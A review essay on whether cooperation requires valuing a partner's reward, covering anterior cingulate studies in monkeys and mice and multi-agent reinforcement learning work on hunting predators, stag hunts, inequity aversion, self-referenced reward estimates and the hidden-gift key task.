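Basile and colleagues conclude that monkeys need the anterior cingulate to learn to value another monkey's reward, and suggest that the old preference may have survived as a habit. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* points out that the damage may instead have stopped the monkeys from learning which image meant juice for whom. Oddly, when a measuring cylinder took the other monkey's place, two of the damaged monkeys developed a slight preference for filling it over giving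 juice to nobody. This counts against the second explanation, because they could apparently still learn to tell such offers apart. But the experiment had only three monkeys in each group, and one undamaged monkey also failed to develop a preference for rewarding another monkey, so the evidence is weak either way.

In these juice experiments, the second monkey only received or missed a reward, and the two animals had no shared task. *Visuo-frontal interactions during social learning in freely moving macaques* describes pairs that did cooperate, moving trays of food within reach by pressing their buttons at the same time. However, the recordings covered visual and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and did not include the cingulate areas where Chang and colleagues found responses to another's reward.

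### Mice that wait for each other

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) recorded from the anterior cingulate of mice as they cooperated. Two thirsty mice stood on opposite sides of a transparent, perforated divider. Each had a port to poke with its nose at one end of its compartment and a water port at the other. Both mice got water if they poked within a set time of each other; otherwise, neither got any. The researchers shortened the time allowed from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then 0.75 over 30 daily sessions.

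About three quarters of the 38 pairs of mice coordinated better than chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the timing of one mouse's pokes. Trained mice approached the divider more, waited near the nose port when their partner was late, and touched noses through the divider just before poking. An opaque divider sharply reduced their success, so they weren't relying on timing alone.

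One control experiment bears on whether the mice cared if their partner got water. The first mouse got water whenever it poked, while the second got water only if their pokes coincided. The second mouse did no better than chance. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that success requires more than copying a partner. The result also suggests that the first mouse didn't wait for its partner often enough to help. But these pairs had never worked for joint rewards, and the first mouse may not have known that its timing mattered.

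In the other experiment, one mouse in a trained pair could drink freely before the session. It then poked much less, so its thirsty partner got less water too. This is like the test of children who had already received their prize. If the partner's drinking were rewarding in itself, the mouse would still have had a reason to poke. It may not have realized that its partner was thirsty, or may have cared too little to make the effort. Either way, the prospect of joint success was not enough to keep it working.

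Jiang and colleagues recorded from 12,798 neurons in 17 pairs of mice. Some neurons responded to a mouse's own position relative to the nose port and others to its partner's. With the opaque divider in place, the fraction responding to the partner's position fell by 76%, compared with 23% for the mouse's own. Mice with more partner-position neurons cooperated better. The neurons' activity also differed between "hold" decisions, when a mouse waited because its partner was far away, and "proceed" decisions, when both were close and it went ahead.

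The mice represented their partner's position more strongly just before a successful poke, when they needed it to coordinate, than while they were drinking. A mouse that was following how its partner fared might be expected to keep watching once the water arrived, though it could do so without tracking its partner's exact position.

Other neurons responded to successful pokes but not to misses. A successful poke always brought water to both mice, so such a neuron could be responding to the mouse's own expected water, to its partner's, or to the two having poked together. The experiment found neurons for the partner's position and for decisions based on it, but it can't show whether any neurons represented the partner's reward. To separate the rewards, the researchers would need trials in which a coordinated poke gave water to only one mouse, and both knew which.

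Silencing the anterior cingulate reduced the number of successful trials. The mice poked about as often as before, but they approached, waited and interacted less, and their timing was worse. Their general sociability did not change. The researchers also used light to silence the area for one second at a time. Success fell when they did this before the poke, but doing it after a successful poke had no effect on the next trial.

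The silencing affected all kinds of neurons in the area, so it can't show which representation the mice needed. Basile and colleagues cite a study in which rats became more willing to shock another rat when researchers deactivated their anterior cingulate, so the silenced mice may also have lost some concern for their partners. But that wouldn't explain their failure, because a mouse that stopped caring about its partner's water would still want its own, which it could get only by waiting for its partner. Losing track of the partner's position, or of how to respond to it, explains the poor timing better.

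### The same task for artificial agents

Jiang and colleagues also trained pairs of artificial agents on a version of the task. Each agent moved around a grid on its own side of a barrier and had to poke within two time steps of its partner, then collect its "water". The port locations varied, so a fixed routine wouldn't work. An agent gained 4 points for a successful joint poke, and lost 0.5 for a miss and 0.1 for every step.

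Each agent had its own neural network, trained to maximize only that agent's reward, so w, the weight on the partner's reward, was zero in the training signal. The agents still learned to cooperate and, like the mice, to wait. This isn't surprising, because a joint poke rewarded both agents or neither.

The trained agents needed information about their partner to cooperate. They made far fewer successful pokes when the researchers hid the partner's location. Agents trained without that information learned to get water when they could do so alone, but did not learn to cooperate. Compared with agents trained to poke independently, cooperative agents also had more artificial neurons whose activity varied with the partner's distance from its port. This amounts to a simple model of the partner, like those researchers have found in other trained networks.

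The researchers also removed units from the networks according to what the units responded to, which they hadn't done in the mice. "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were near their ports, and "hold" units when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away. Removing either kind greatly reduced successful pokes, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. Random removal still had little effect when the researchers removed enough units to match the proceed and hold units' share of the network's activity.

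Losing the proceed units cut the total number of pokes by 73%, so those agents had largely stopped trying. Losing the hold units is more informative, because those agents poked about as often as before but missed more, no longer holding back when their partner was far away. Removing part of their partner model made cooperation fail while leaving them able to poke. The researchers had selected the units by position, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an agent lost an estimate of its partner's reward.

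One signal in the networks resembles pleasure in a partner's success, but it depended on whether the agent could also be rewarded. Alongside its choice of action, each network produced a value estimate, a forecast of future reward. In agents trained to cooperate, this estimate rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was close enough to its own port for a joint reward to be within reach. If the agent was too far away to join in, neither would be rewarded, and the estimate was no higher than in agents trained to poke independently.

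The forecast would therefore have risen and fallen in much the same way if it had tracked the partner's reward. We know it predicted the agent's own reward because the researchers trained it to do so. They have no comparable record for the mouse neurons that responded to successful pokes.

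## Selfish predators that learn to hunt together

Jiang's artificial agents could only succeed together, but in a hunt one predator can take the whole prey. If predators that gain nothing from a partner's catch still learn to hunt as a team, then this kind of cooperation doesn't require valuing a partner's reward.

Lions and chimpanzees sometimes divide roles during a hunt, with one animal chasing the prey while another blocks its escape. Biologists have often taken this as a sign of advanced cognition, but Nagoya University's *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024) points out that crocodiles and fish behave in similar ways. Tomasello has suggested that even chimpanzees may hunt together without a joint goal. On his account, each chimpanzee does whatever gives it the best chance of getting the prey, based on where the others are.

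### Dividing the prize by distance

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with simulated predators in *Sharing rewards undermines coordinated hunting*. The workshop version of their paper, *Sharing is Not Needed*, describes the game. Several predators chase one prey around a flat area with two obstacles. A predator bites the prey by bumping into it, and one bite in five is fatal. Predators earn a reward only for a kill, and each loses reward in proportion to the force it uses to move. The prey learns too, and loses reward whenever a predator bites or kills it.

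The researchers trained the predators with a method called MADDPG. Each predator chooses its movements using only what it can observe. Those movements are then scored using the other agents' observations and predictions of their next actions as well, and training adjusts the predator towards movements with higher scores. The selfish hunters therefore had a built-in partner model during training, although their reward didn't depend on how their partners fared. The experiment can test whether hunters need to value a partner's reward, but not whether they can hunt together without a partner model.

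After each kill, the predators divided a fixed prize according to how close they were:

share ∝ (d + 1 − k)^(−s)

Here d is a predator's distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is the researchers' "selfish index". Suppose one of two predators is as close to the kill as possible (d = k) and the other is one unit further away (d = k + 1). The expression in brackets is then 1 for the nearer predator and 2 for the other.

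| Selfish index s | Nearer predator's share | Further predator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 |

Zhao and colleagues used seven values of s, six from 0 to 2.5 and one of 10,000, at which the nearest predator gets practically everything. They also varied the number of predators, the cost of moving and the speed of the prey. Each group trained for 60,000 episodes of 75 time steps. They then counted each group's kills per episode against prey chosen at random from all the trained prey, so that no group benefited from having trained with easy prey.

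The most selfish hunters did best. Their kills rose linearly with group size, while groups that split the prize evenly killed no more, or even fewer, as they grew. Faster prey and a larger penalty for moving reduced kills under every sharing rule, but the penalty hurt the even splitters most. They hardly moved when there was even a small penalty, and when it reached a cost ratio of 0.01 they earned nothing, while selfish groups still hunted successfully at the highest penalty the researchers tried. The even splitters were free riding, with each hunter leaving the work to the others because it would get its share anyway.

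The researchers also trained groups of selfish hunters for another 60,000 episodes, either under the same rule or with an even split of the prize. The groups that changed to an even split made significantly fewer kills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that successful hunting with a shared prize is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no hunter can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Their test is indirect because all the hunters kept learning at the same time. A more direct test would be to fix the others' behaviour, retrain one hunter and check whether it gains by idling.

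Splitting the reward evenly also reduced kills when moving carried no penalty. Free riding can't easily explain that, because a hunter then gains nothing by idling. An even split may instead be harder to learn from. A hunter gets the same share whether it cornered the prey or wandered off, so it learns little from the reward about which of its movements helped.

### A quarter of the prey

Every hunter in the experiment had w = 0 in the formula for u, including the ones that split the prize evenly, which Zhao and colleagues call "unselfish". The selfish index changed each hunter's share of the prize, but each still maximized its own share minus its own effort. Similarly, flatmates can agree to split the money from a garage sale without caring about one another, and each may hope that the others will carry the boxes.

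Suppose four predators evenly split prey worth 12. Three are already hunting, and the fourth can raise the chance of a catch by 0.2 if it joins, which takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of reward. Its share of a catch is 3, so joining brings it an expected 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. This is less than the effort, so it stays idle. If it gives its partners' rewards full weight (w = 1), it counts all four shares, so joining brings 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and it joins. Its partners' effort doesn't affect the decision if they hunt equally hard either way.

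A team reward also gets the fourth hunter to join, because it divides the effort as well as the prize. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, describe agents that exchange fixed proportions of their rewards. If each of four agents keeps a quarter of its own reward and gives a quarter to each of the others, they all end up with a quarter of the group's total, so whatever is best for the group is best for each of them. In the example, the fourth hunter then gets a quarter of the expected gain and bears a quarter of the effort.

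| What the fourth hunter counts | Expected gain | Effort counted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the prey, and all of its own effort | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| A quarter of the prey and a quarter of everyone's effort | 0.6 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| Everyone's portions and everyone's effort | 2.4 | 1 | +1.4 |

The hunter can care less about its partners than about itself and still join. With weight w on each partner's reward, joining brings 0.6 × (1 + 3w), which exceeds 1 when w is above 2/9. A selfish hunter (w = 0) would join if it had only one partner, since half the prey is worth 6 and joining would bring 1.2, but with two partners it would idle because joining would bring only 0.8. An even split discourages effort more as the group grows, which may be why Zhao's larger groups of even splitters did no better than smaller ones.

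*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) includes a game with the same conflict, which it describes as a free-rider tension. Two predators share their captures, but each is penalized for its own steps.

A hunter that keeps whatever it kills has a stronger reason to join. Suppose three hunters catch the prey 40% of the time, four catch it 60% of the time, and each hunter is equally likely to make the kill. The fourth hunter makes the kill 15% of the time, which is worth 1.8 to it. That exceeds its effort of 1, so it joins. If four hunters also succeeded only 40% of the time, the fourth would still make the kill 10% of the time, which is worth 1.2. It would still join, even though it would only be taking kills that the others would have made. A hunter with w = 1 would stay out. Kill counts don't include this wasted effort, so the group with the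 most kills may not gain the most after effort is subtracted.

Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against splitting a prize while penalizing each hunter for its own movement. They don't show that valuing partners is harmful, because none of the seven rules made a hunter count the whole group's gain. Researchers could easily add such a condition by keeping the movement penalty and giving every hunter the full prize after each kill.

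The calculation shows what a hunter has reason to do, but training may not produce that behavior. Willis and colleagues note that agents with a team reward can become "lazy" because it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit. Full valuing has the same problem, since every hunter gains whenever any of them succeeds.

A team reward doesn't always fail this way. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on a single group reward, with no estimate of what any agent had contributed. The groups' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. All the agents used the same network, though, so no agent could learn to free-ride separately from the others. In tests of collective action, training didn't improve cooperation uniformly.

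Selfish training also works less well in other games. In one that Willis and colleagues used, agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept their patches productive, but groups of five to seven stripped them. Each agent got the full benefit of the apples it picked, while slower regrowth left fewer apples for the whole group. Zhao's hunters had no stock of prey to preserve.

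### Paying every hunter in full

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues found that sharing helped predators learn to divide roles. This seems to be the opposite conclusion about sharing, but they used the term differently. When one predator caught the prey, every predator earned a full point instead of a share of one. In the "individual" condition, only the predator that made the catch earned the point. Predators weren't penalized for moving, but they lost a point for leaving the area.

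*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a design choice for a similar game. The designer can give each predator the same reward for a capture however many predators there are, or divide a fixed reward among them. The first option is close to full valuing. A predator with w = 1 in Tsutsui's individual condition would gain 1 whichever predator made the catch, as every predator did in the shared condition. The training signal in the shared condition therefore gave a partner's catch a weight of 1.

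Tsutsui and colleagues trained each predator separately, with its own network, and each treated the others as part of its environment. Unlike Zhao's agents, the predators had no built-in predictions of what other agents would do. The researchers tested one, two or three predators that were faster than the prey, equally fast or slower. A lone predator that was at least as fast as the prey nearly always caught it, so they focused their analysis on slower predators, for which help was useful.

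When two slow predators had individual rewards, both chased the prey. When they shared rewards, one chased the prey while the other mostly stayed where it could block the prey's escape. The researchers compared maps of where each predator and the prey spent their time. The correlations between the predators' maps and the prey's map were 0.83 and 0.78 with individual rewards, and 0.65 and 0.01 with shared rewards.

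With three predators, the group did about as well whether or not its members shared rewards. Tsutsui and colleagues compared each group's success rate with how often it would succeed if its members didn't affect one another's chances. If a lone predator succeeds with probability p, n predators should succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if p is 0.2, two should succeed 36% of the time and three 49%. The groups did much better than this prediction, except for pairs with individual rewards.

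Three selfish predators therefore achieved more together than predicted. This is better evidence of teamwork than the straight-line rise in kills in Zhao's experiment, which would also occur if each hunter worked alone and made the same number of kills. It isn't conclusive, since prey fleeing one predator can run into another by accident. But the researchers also saw individually rewarded predators use the edge of the area and the movements of other predators to block the prey's escape.

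One of the study's reviewers doubted that hunting without a shared reward should count as cooperation. In reply, Tsutsui and colleagues accepted that it might be a more limited form, and gave the example of giant moray eels and groupers, which hunt together but don't share the prey. If cooperation has to involve a shared reward, selfish predators can't be a counterexample to the claim that it requires valuing a partner's reward, however well they coordinate. But that claim would then be partly true by definition.

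Both studies are useful because the researchers chose every reward and could change one while leaving the rest of the game alone. But the networks were small, with no more than 128 units in a layer, so the results are not a guide to what current AI systems can do. Both games also had only one prey, so the hunters never had to agree on a target. In *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Collective Hunting*, Gong, Tang and colleagues found that people hunting together could cooperate well even with many possible targets, which they interpret as evidence of joint commitment. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that selfishness alone is far from enough for most of the cooperation people need.

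### A partner model in the weights

Tsutsui's predators had no component for modelling a partner. The reviewers objected that the predators might still have had a partner model, because training could have stored one implicitly in the network's weights. One reviewer suggested looking for it with a linear probe, a simple program for testing whether a particular piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. Another remarked that a predator's estimates of how much reward each action will bring already depend partly on how competent the others are. For example, waiting by the exit brings more reward if a partner is good at cornering prey.

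Tsutsui and colleagues responded by narrowing their claim. They had originally written that the predators hunted without modelling each other's competence or sharing intentions, but in the published paper they wrote that the predators hunted without explicit mechanisms comparable to aspects of theory of mind. In their reply to the reviewers, they say it is certain that the predators didn't infer others' mental states. That is probably true, but the absence of a component for inferring mental states can't establish it, just as the absence of a partner-modelling component can't establish that the predators had no partner model.

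A better argument is that simple rules can produce similar hunting. Tsutsui and colleagues wrote rules by hand for two predators, based on what the pair with shared rewards had learned. Each predator checks which of them is closer to the prey, and the closer one chases. If the first predator is farther away, it approaches or takes a shortcut. If the second is farther away, it can go to a fixed point near the top or bottom of the area and wait in ambush. These rules use the partner's position, but they include no prediction of its next move and no estimate of its reward. The original pair learned from a signal that gave full weight to a partner's catch, but a predator could hunt in much the same way without computing that weight.

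The trained networks may still have contained more than the rules, but they received only positions and velocities, which limited what they could represent. If a partner kept moving as before but no longer earned anything from a catch, a trained predator would receive the same inputs and make the same choices. It could have a built-in assumption that other predators are trying to catch the prey, but its only evidence of what a particular partner stood to gain was that partner's movements.

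A probe for the partner's reward would be more informative in the individual condition than in the shared one, where a predator that predicts its own reward also predicts its partner's. A selfish predator with individual rewards still has a reason to track its partner's chance of making the catch, because it gets nothing if the partner catches the prey first. A successful probe could therefore mean that the predator represents something its partner gains from, without valuing it.

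Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used linear probes to test whether the memory of agents playing a cooking game held information about a partner's speed. Each agent worked with partners that were fast at preparing ingredients, serving soup, both or neither, and it could tell its partner which job to do. It had no component for modelling others and learned only from a reward it shared with its partner. At the start of an episode, the probes predicted the partner's speed no better than chance, but they improved as the two worked together. The probes did much worse on agents trained without the ability to assign jobs, which had less use for the information.

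The reviewers were therefore right that a network can develop a partner model without a component for it. Unlike the agents in the cooking game, Tsutsui's predators had no memory, so they couldn't build up a picture of a new partner during a hunt, but their weights could still have reflected the habits of the partners they trained with. Even in the cooking game, the probes detected how fast a partner worked, not its goal.

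## Agents rewarded for how their partners fare

Tsutsui's slow predators divided their roles when each earned a full point for its partner's catch. This reward in effect gave them a social preference, a term in an agent's objective that depends on how others fare. Other researchers have added such terms on purpose. Because they choose w, the weight on a partner's reward, they can compare agents with and without a social preference in the same game.

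### What caring does in a stag hunt

Suppose that in a stag hunt each agent gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 3 for hunting hares and 0 for hunting the stag alone. Whether both are hunting the stag or both are hunting hares, neither gains by switching alone. Which outcome they settle on depends on what each expects the other to do.

As in the earlier calculation for children and chimpanzees, an agent that values its partner's reward needs less confidence to take the risk, because a partner who goes for the stag gets nothing without its help. With these numbers, it goes for the stag when it thinks the probability that its partner will do so is above

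3 / (4 + 4w)

The threshold is 3/4 for a selfish agent, 1/2 at w = 1/2, and 3/8 at w = 1.

A caring agent can also change what a selfish partner does. Suppose both agents start out 65% sure that the other will hunt the stag, and after each round each agent's belief moves a tenth of the way towards what its partner just did. Two selfish agents hunt hares every round and grow less confident each time. If one of them has w = 1, it hunts the stag from the first round. It gets nothing for four rounds, after which the selfish partner is 77% sure of it and joins in. If both had started only 50% sure, the caring agent would have given up after three rounds, because its confidence would have dropped below 3/8 before its partner's rose above 3/4.

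In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that raising either agent's w in games like this one widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. They then trained agents with w = 0 or w = 1 by trial and error. In the simple two-player game, making one agent care about its partner's reward worked almost as well as making both care. The caring agent's own reward can also rise, because it gets a share of the stag, so even a designer interested only in his own agent's reward may want it to value its partner's.

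One caring agent had less influence in some of the other games. A caring agent helped a lot when it was at the center of a group of five and the other four played only with it, but made little difference when all five played with one another. In another game, the success of a joint project depended on the player who put in the least effort, and even five caring agents coordinated poorly. The researchers also built a grid world where the stag chased the nearest agent and gored anyone who met it alone. Agents ran into the stag early in training and learned to avoid it, and a single caring agent usually learned to avoid it too.

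These results support the idea that valuing a partner's reward helps cooperation, but they also show that it isn't enough when the difficulty is coordination. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that in a social dilemma, a partner may exploit an agent that values its partner's reward.

### Guilt and envy

An agent can also care about the gap between its reward and its partner's. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula for this from behavioural economics. For two players, it is

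u = own reward − α × (how far behind the partner) − β × (how far ahead of the partner)

They compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. With more players, each term averages the gaps between one player and all the others.

We can translate this into w. An agent that is ahead has u = (1 − β) × own reward + β × partner's reward, so its w is β / (1 − β). An agent that is behind has a w of −α / (1 + α). Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which in a two-player game would mean a w of about 0.05 when ahead and −0.83 when behind. Such an agent values its partner's reward slightly when ahead, but would give up much of its own reward to reduce its partner's when behind.

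The researchers trained groups of five agents on two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted water source, and cleaning earns no reward. Guilt helped in this game because an agent that ate while others cleaned lost reward immediately, long before the apples ran out. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and agents can fine one another with a beam. Envy helped more in this game, even when only one agent in five had it, because it gave that agent a reason to punish agents that took too much. So an agent with w below zero can help keep a group cooperating.

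Peysakhovich and Lerer added the partner's reward to the agent's training signal, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe a smoothed record of everyone's rewards. People and animals have no such record of one another's rewards.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) asked whether agents could do without being given their partner's reward. They start from psychologists' distinction between two parts of empathy, estimating how someone else is doing and being motivated to care about it. These correspond closely to representing a partner's reward and valuing it. Earlier agents with social preferences had the motivation but didn't have to make the estimate, because the programmer gave them the partner's reward directly.

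In the new method, each agent receives its own reward and a record of what every agent observed and did, but not the other agents' rewards.

1. The agent trains a small model to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. An agent that has eaten apples learns that the step in which it reaches an apple is worth 1.
2. It applies the same model to its partners' steps. When a partner reaches an apple, the model returns about 1, which is what the agent would have earned in the partner's place.
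3. It puts these estimates into an ordinary social preference, such as benevolence or inequity aversion, where the true rewards used to go.

Every observation is centred on the agent that makes it, so a model trained on one agent's observations also works on another's. Each agent also stores its own rewarded steps and keeps training the model on them. Without this continued training, an agent that had settled into cleaning the river might forget how much reward an apple gives and no longer detect when a partner got one.

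The researchers tried two ways of using the estimates. The first, self-referenced reward, adds the social term to the agent's reward, and training then proceeds as usual. An agent averse to inequality, for example, loses some reward for each step that leaves it ahead.

The second method, self-referenced advantage, changes how much credit each action gets, not the reward itself. In ordinary training of this kind, the agent forecasts its future reward, and an action becomes more likely if things then go better than forecast. With self-referenced advantage, the agent also estimates how much better or worse than forecast things go for each partner. It uses its own forecast to judge the partner's position and its own reward model to judge what happened next. It then averages these differences across partners, multiplies the average by a weight, and adds the result to its own difference. If the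 agent cleans the river and its partners do better than it would have expected in their place, cleaning gets some of the credit.

Some agents also used their forecast to judge what a partner was about to earn. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing so far, so it seems worse off than one that has been eating apples, even though apples will soon grow for it too. Adding the forecast to its past rewards corrects for this.

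### Levers, rivers and apples

Mohamed and colleagues tested the method on three games. In Escape Room, five agents are locked in, and the door opens only if at least three pull a lever at once. Each agent that pulls loses 1, and each agent at the open door earns 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents losing 1 each and two earning 10 each. If two agents are already pulling and two are waiting at the door, a fifth that pulls loses 1 and brings the other four an average gain of 5. A benevolent agent should therefore pull if it gives that average gain a weight above 1/5, while a selfish one should never pull.

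The other two games are versions of the ones Hughes and colleagues used, with five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, an agent that fires the beam loses 1 and its target loses 50. The table gives the average total return per episode, with the worst-off agent's return in brackets. The benevolent agents with their own estimates used self-referenced advantage, and the inequity-averse ones used self-referenced reward with the forecast.

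| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, shown true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Benevolent, own estimates | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
| Inequity-averse, shown true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, own estimates | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

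In the first two games, agents that estimated their partners' rewards did far better than selfish agents and about as well as agents shown the true rewards. In Clean Up, they also divided the work and the apples more evenly. Among the benevolent agents shown the true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents that used their own estimates each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

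In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of their partners' rewards than with the true rewards, probably because only the agents with estimates also had the forecast. The forecast roughly doubled their total, which implies that without it they would have produced less than the agents shown the true rewards. When agents saw the true rewards and had strong guilt (a penalty for being ahead), they stopped eating altogether, because anyone who ate looked far ahead of the cleaners. The researchers therefore gave these agents only a weak guilt penalty.

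Inequity aversion worked only as part of the reward, because an agent learns to avoid being ahead only if being ahead lowers its reward. Benevolence generally worked better as a change to the credit, but it became weaker in larger groups. The credit is an average over all the partners, so each agent's action affects it less as the group grows. In Escape Room, agents with this form of benevolence reached about two thirds of the best total in a group of ten, but none of it in a group of twelve.

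### Where the estimates fell short

In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents that estimated their partners' rewards produced twice as much as selfish agents and ate their apples about four times later in the episode, so they had learned some restraint. But agents shown the true rewards produced 50% more than those that estimated them. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to poor estimates. The reward model in this game had to rely on image features that the agent had learned for choosing actions, and the beam's penalty of 50 overwhelmed the single point for an apple.

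Most of the agents gained little from the extra apples. When benevolent agents saw the true rewards, one of the seven ended up with about 560 of the 657 points. The worst-off agent did better in the selfish group than in any of the four caring groups in the table. The researchers also trained a control group in which they only rescaled each agent's own reward, with no term for anyone else's. This group scored 302 in total, and its poorest agent scored 31. Some of the improvement over ordinary selfish agents may therefore have nothing to do with rewarding agents for others' welfare.

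In another test, each agent saw only a small window around itself and had to judge its partners from what they saw through their own windows. The benevolent agents with estimates still cooperated in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The inequity-averse agents earned nothing in Clean Up unless they had a memory, even though their estimates were as accurate as before, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The forecast caused the failure, since adding it to agents that saw the true rewards also reduced their total to nothing. The inequity-averse agents without a memory therefore represented their partners' rewards accurately and had a social preference that used them, but didn't cooperate.

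In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode, so they always lost and the other two always won. The researchers then had each agent keep a running estimate of what everyone had earned over many episodes. They also discounted an agent's gains when it was ahead. In one group of five, every agent then made a profit, but their total fell from 17 to about 13. Exactly three agents pulled at the first step in only 18% of episodes, as we would expect if each decided independently. In a related test, replacing the private estimates with one shared record of true rewards hardly helped. The agents needed a way to agree on whose turn it was, as people do when they make a joint commitment.

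### Apples and pears

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that agents can learn to cooperate without access to one another's rewards, but their agents still represent those rewards during training. Each agent estimates every partner's reward at every step instead of receiving it from the programmer. In the main experiments, all the agents also had the same reward function, so an agent with access to its own had access to everyone's.

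The finished policy may not contain the estimate, though. After training, an agent chooses its actions from its own observations, without using the reward model. If a partner then stopped receiving any reward from apples, the agent would keep cleaning the river for it.

This kind of estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose that agent A gets a reward of 1 for an apple and 0 for a pear, and agent B gets the reverse. A gives B's reward a weight of 1/2, and fetching B a fruit reduces A's own reward by 0.2. A's reward model assigns 1 to an apple and 0 to a pear, whoever eats it.

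| What A fetches | A's estimate of B's reward | u as A computes it | B's actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple | 1 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0 |
| A pear | 0 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loses 0.2 by fetching the apple, which does B no good. If w were larger, A would give up even more to deliver fruit that B has no use for. If A is averse to inequality, it will treat B as poor when B has ten pears, but as rich when B has ten apples it can't use, and in that case A might fine B.

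Mohamed and colleagues did test agents with different tastes, but the difference was milder. In Clean Up, two of the five agents earned 2 for an apple instead of 1. The others still estimated that these two earned 1, so they underestimated the reward but were right that apples were good for them. Groups that estimated rewards again shared more evenly than groups shown the true rewards. With estimates, the poorest agent earned 101 instead of 1 when the agents were benevolent, and 224 instead of 117 when they were averse to inequality.

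This doesn't show that misjudging a partner is harmless, because agents shown the true rewards could tell who valued apples more but didn't act on it either. In every group, the two apple-lovers ate about as many apples as the rest and so earned about twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether self-reference would mislead an agent that would otherwise have taken such differences into account. They also say that an agent can't use a model of its own reward to work out a partner's when their rewards come from different events, as A's and B's do. They suggest that an agent could start by assuming others share its tastes and correct that guess by watching what they do.

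Chimpanzees may take the same shortcut, as Duguid and colleagues suggested for the stag hunt. It would usually let them guess well about another chimpanzee.

### Rewards for being in touch

Researchers can also reward agents for interacting, without including the partner's gains in the reward. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) started from Tomasello's view that people find collaboration rewarding in itself, and tried to turn it into a reward an agent could compute.

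Two agents shared a circular track, where each could move left, move right or stay still. An agent received the same buzz whether it crossed the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a distance. Both agents received the buzz only when they crossed each other.

The reward was based on mutual information, a measure of how well one thing can be predicted from another. Each agent compared the buzzes it felt while keeping still with those it produced by moving just afterwards. If the first predicted the second, its partner was influencing it. To measure its influence on its partner, it also compared the buzzes it produced with those it then felt while still. It earned reward when either connection had recently grown stronger, which it could work out from its own sensations and movements alone.

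Agents rewarded for how their partners fared spent most of their contact time with each other. Agents rewarded only for curiosity (finding things they couldn't yet predict) showed no overall preference for company.

Fernando and colleagues then gave the first agent a task. In each episode, it received a signal indicating which half of the track the second agent should be in. It gained 1 for every step the second agent spent there and lost 1 for every step spent in the other half. The second agent didn't see the signal and earned nothing from the task. It didn't cooperate without the reward for interaction. When that reward was included, the first agent learned to guide the second to the correct half, in effect by rewarding it with interaction.

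The second agent helped without valuing the first agent's reward, and nothing in its own reward referred to the task. Its motivation resembles j, the value of doing something together. But the second agent gave up little by helping, since both halves of the track were equally good for it, so a small incentive may have been enough. The two agents had also trained together, and the researchers don't expect what an agent learned with one partner to work with another.

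Rewarding the agents for being influenced also mattered. When the researchers rewarded them only for influencing each other, the agents still sought each other out, but the first agent had more trouble steering the second, which made the second a less useful helper.

### The key that nobody sees

A team reward, which gives every agent the same score, is simpler still. It requires no estimate of what each partner gains, but the agents still have to learn what to do.

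Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, show how hard it can be for agents to learn to cooperate. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, but they share one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 when both doors are open, so the first agent to use the key should drop it where the other can find it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and one that finds the key can't tell whether its partner had it first, so the researchers call the dropped key a hidden gift. They named the task after Manitokan, a practice in which Indigenous nations on the North American plains left goods at effigies for others to use.

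A key is worthless to an agent that has already opened its door, so the game isn't a social dilemma. Even so, with all nine learning methods tested, the agents ended up earning the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. With several methods, they had practically stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't fix this.

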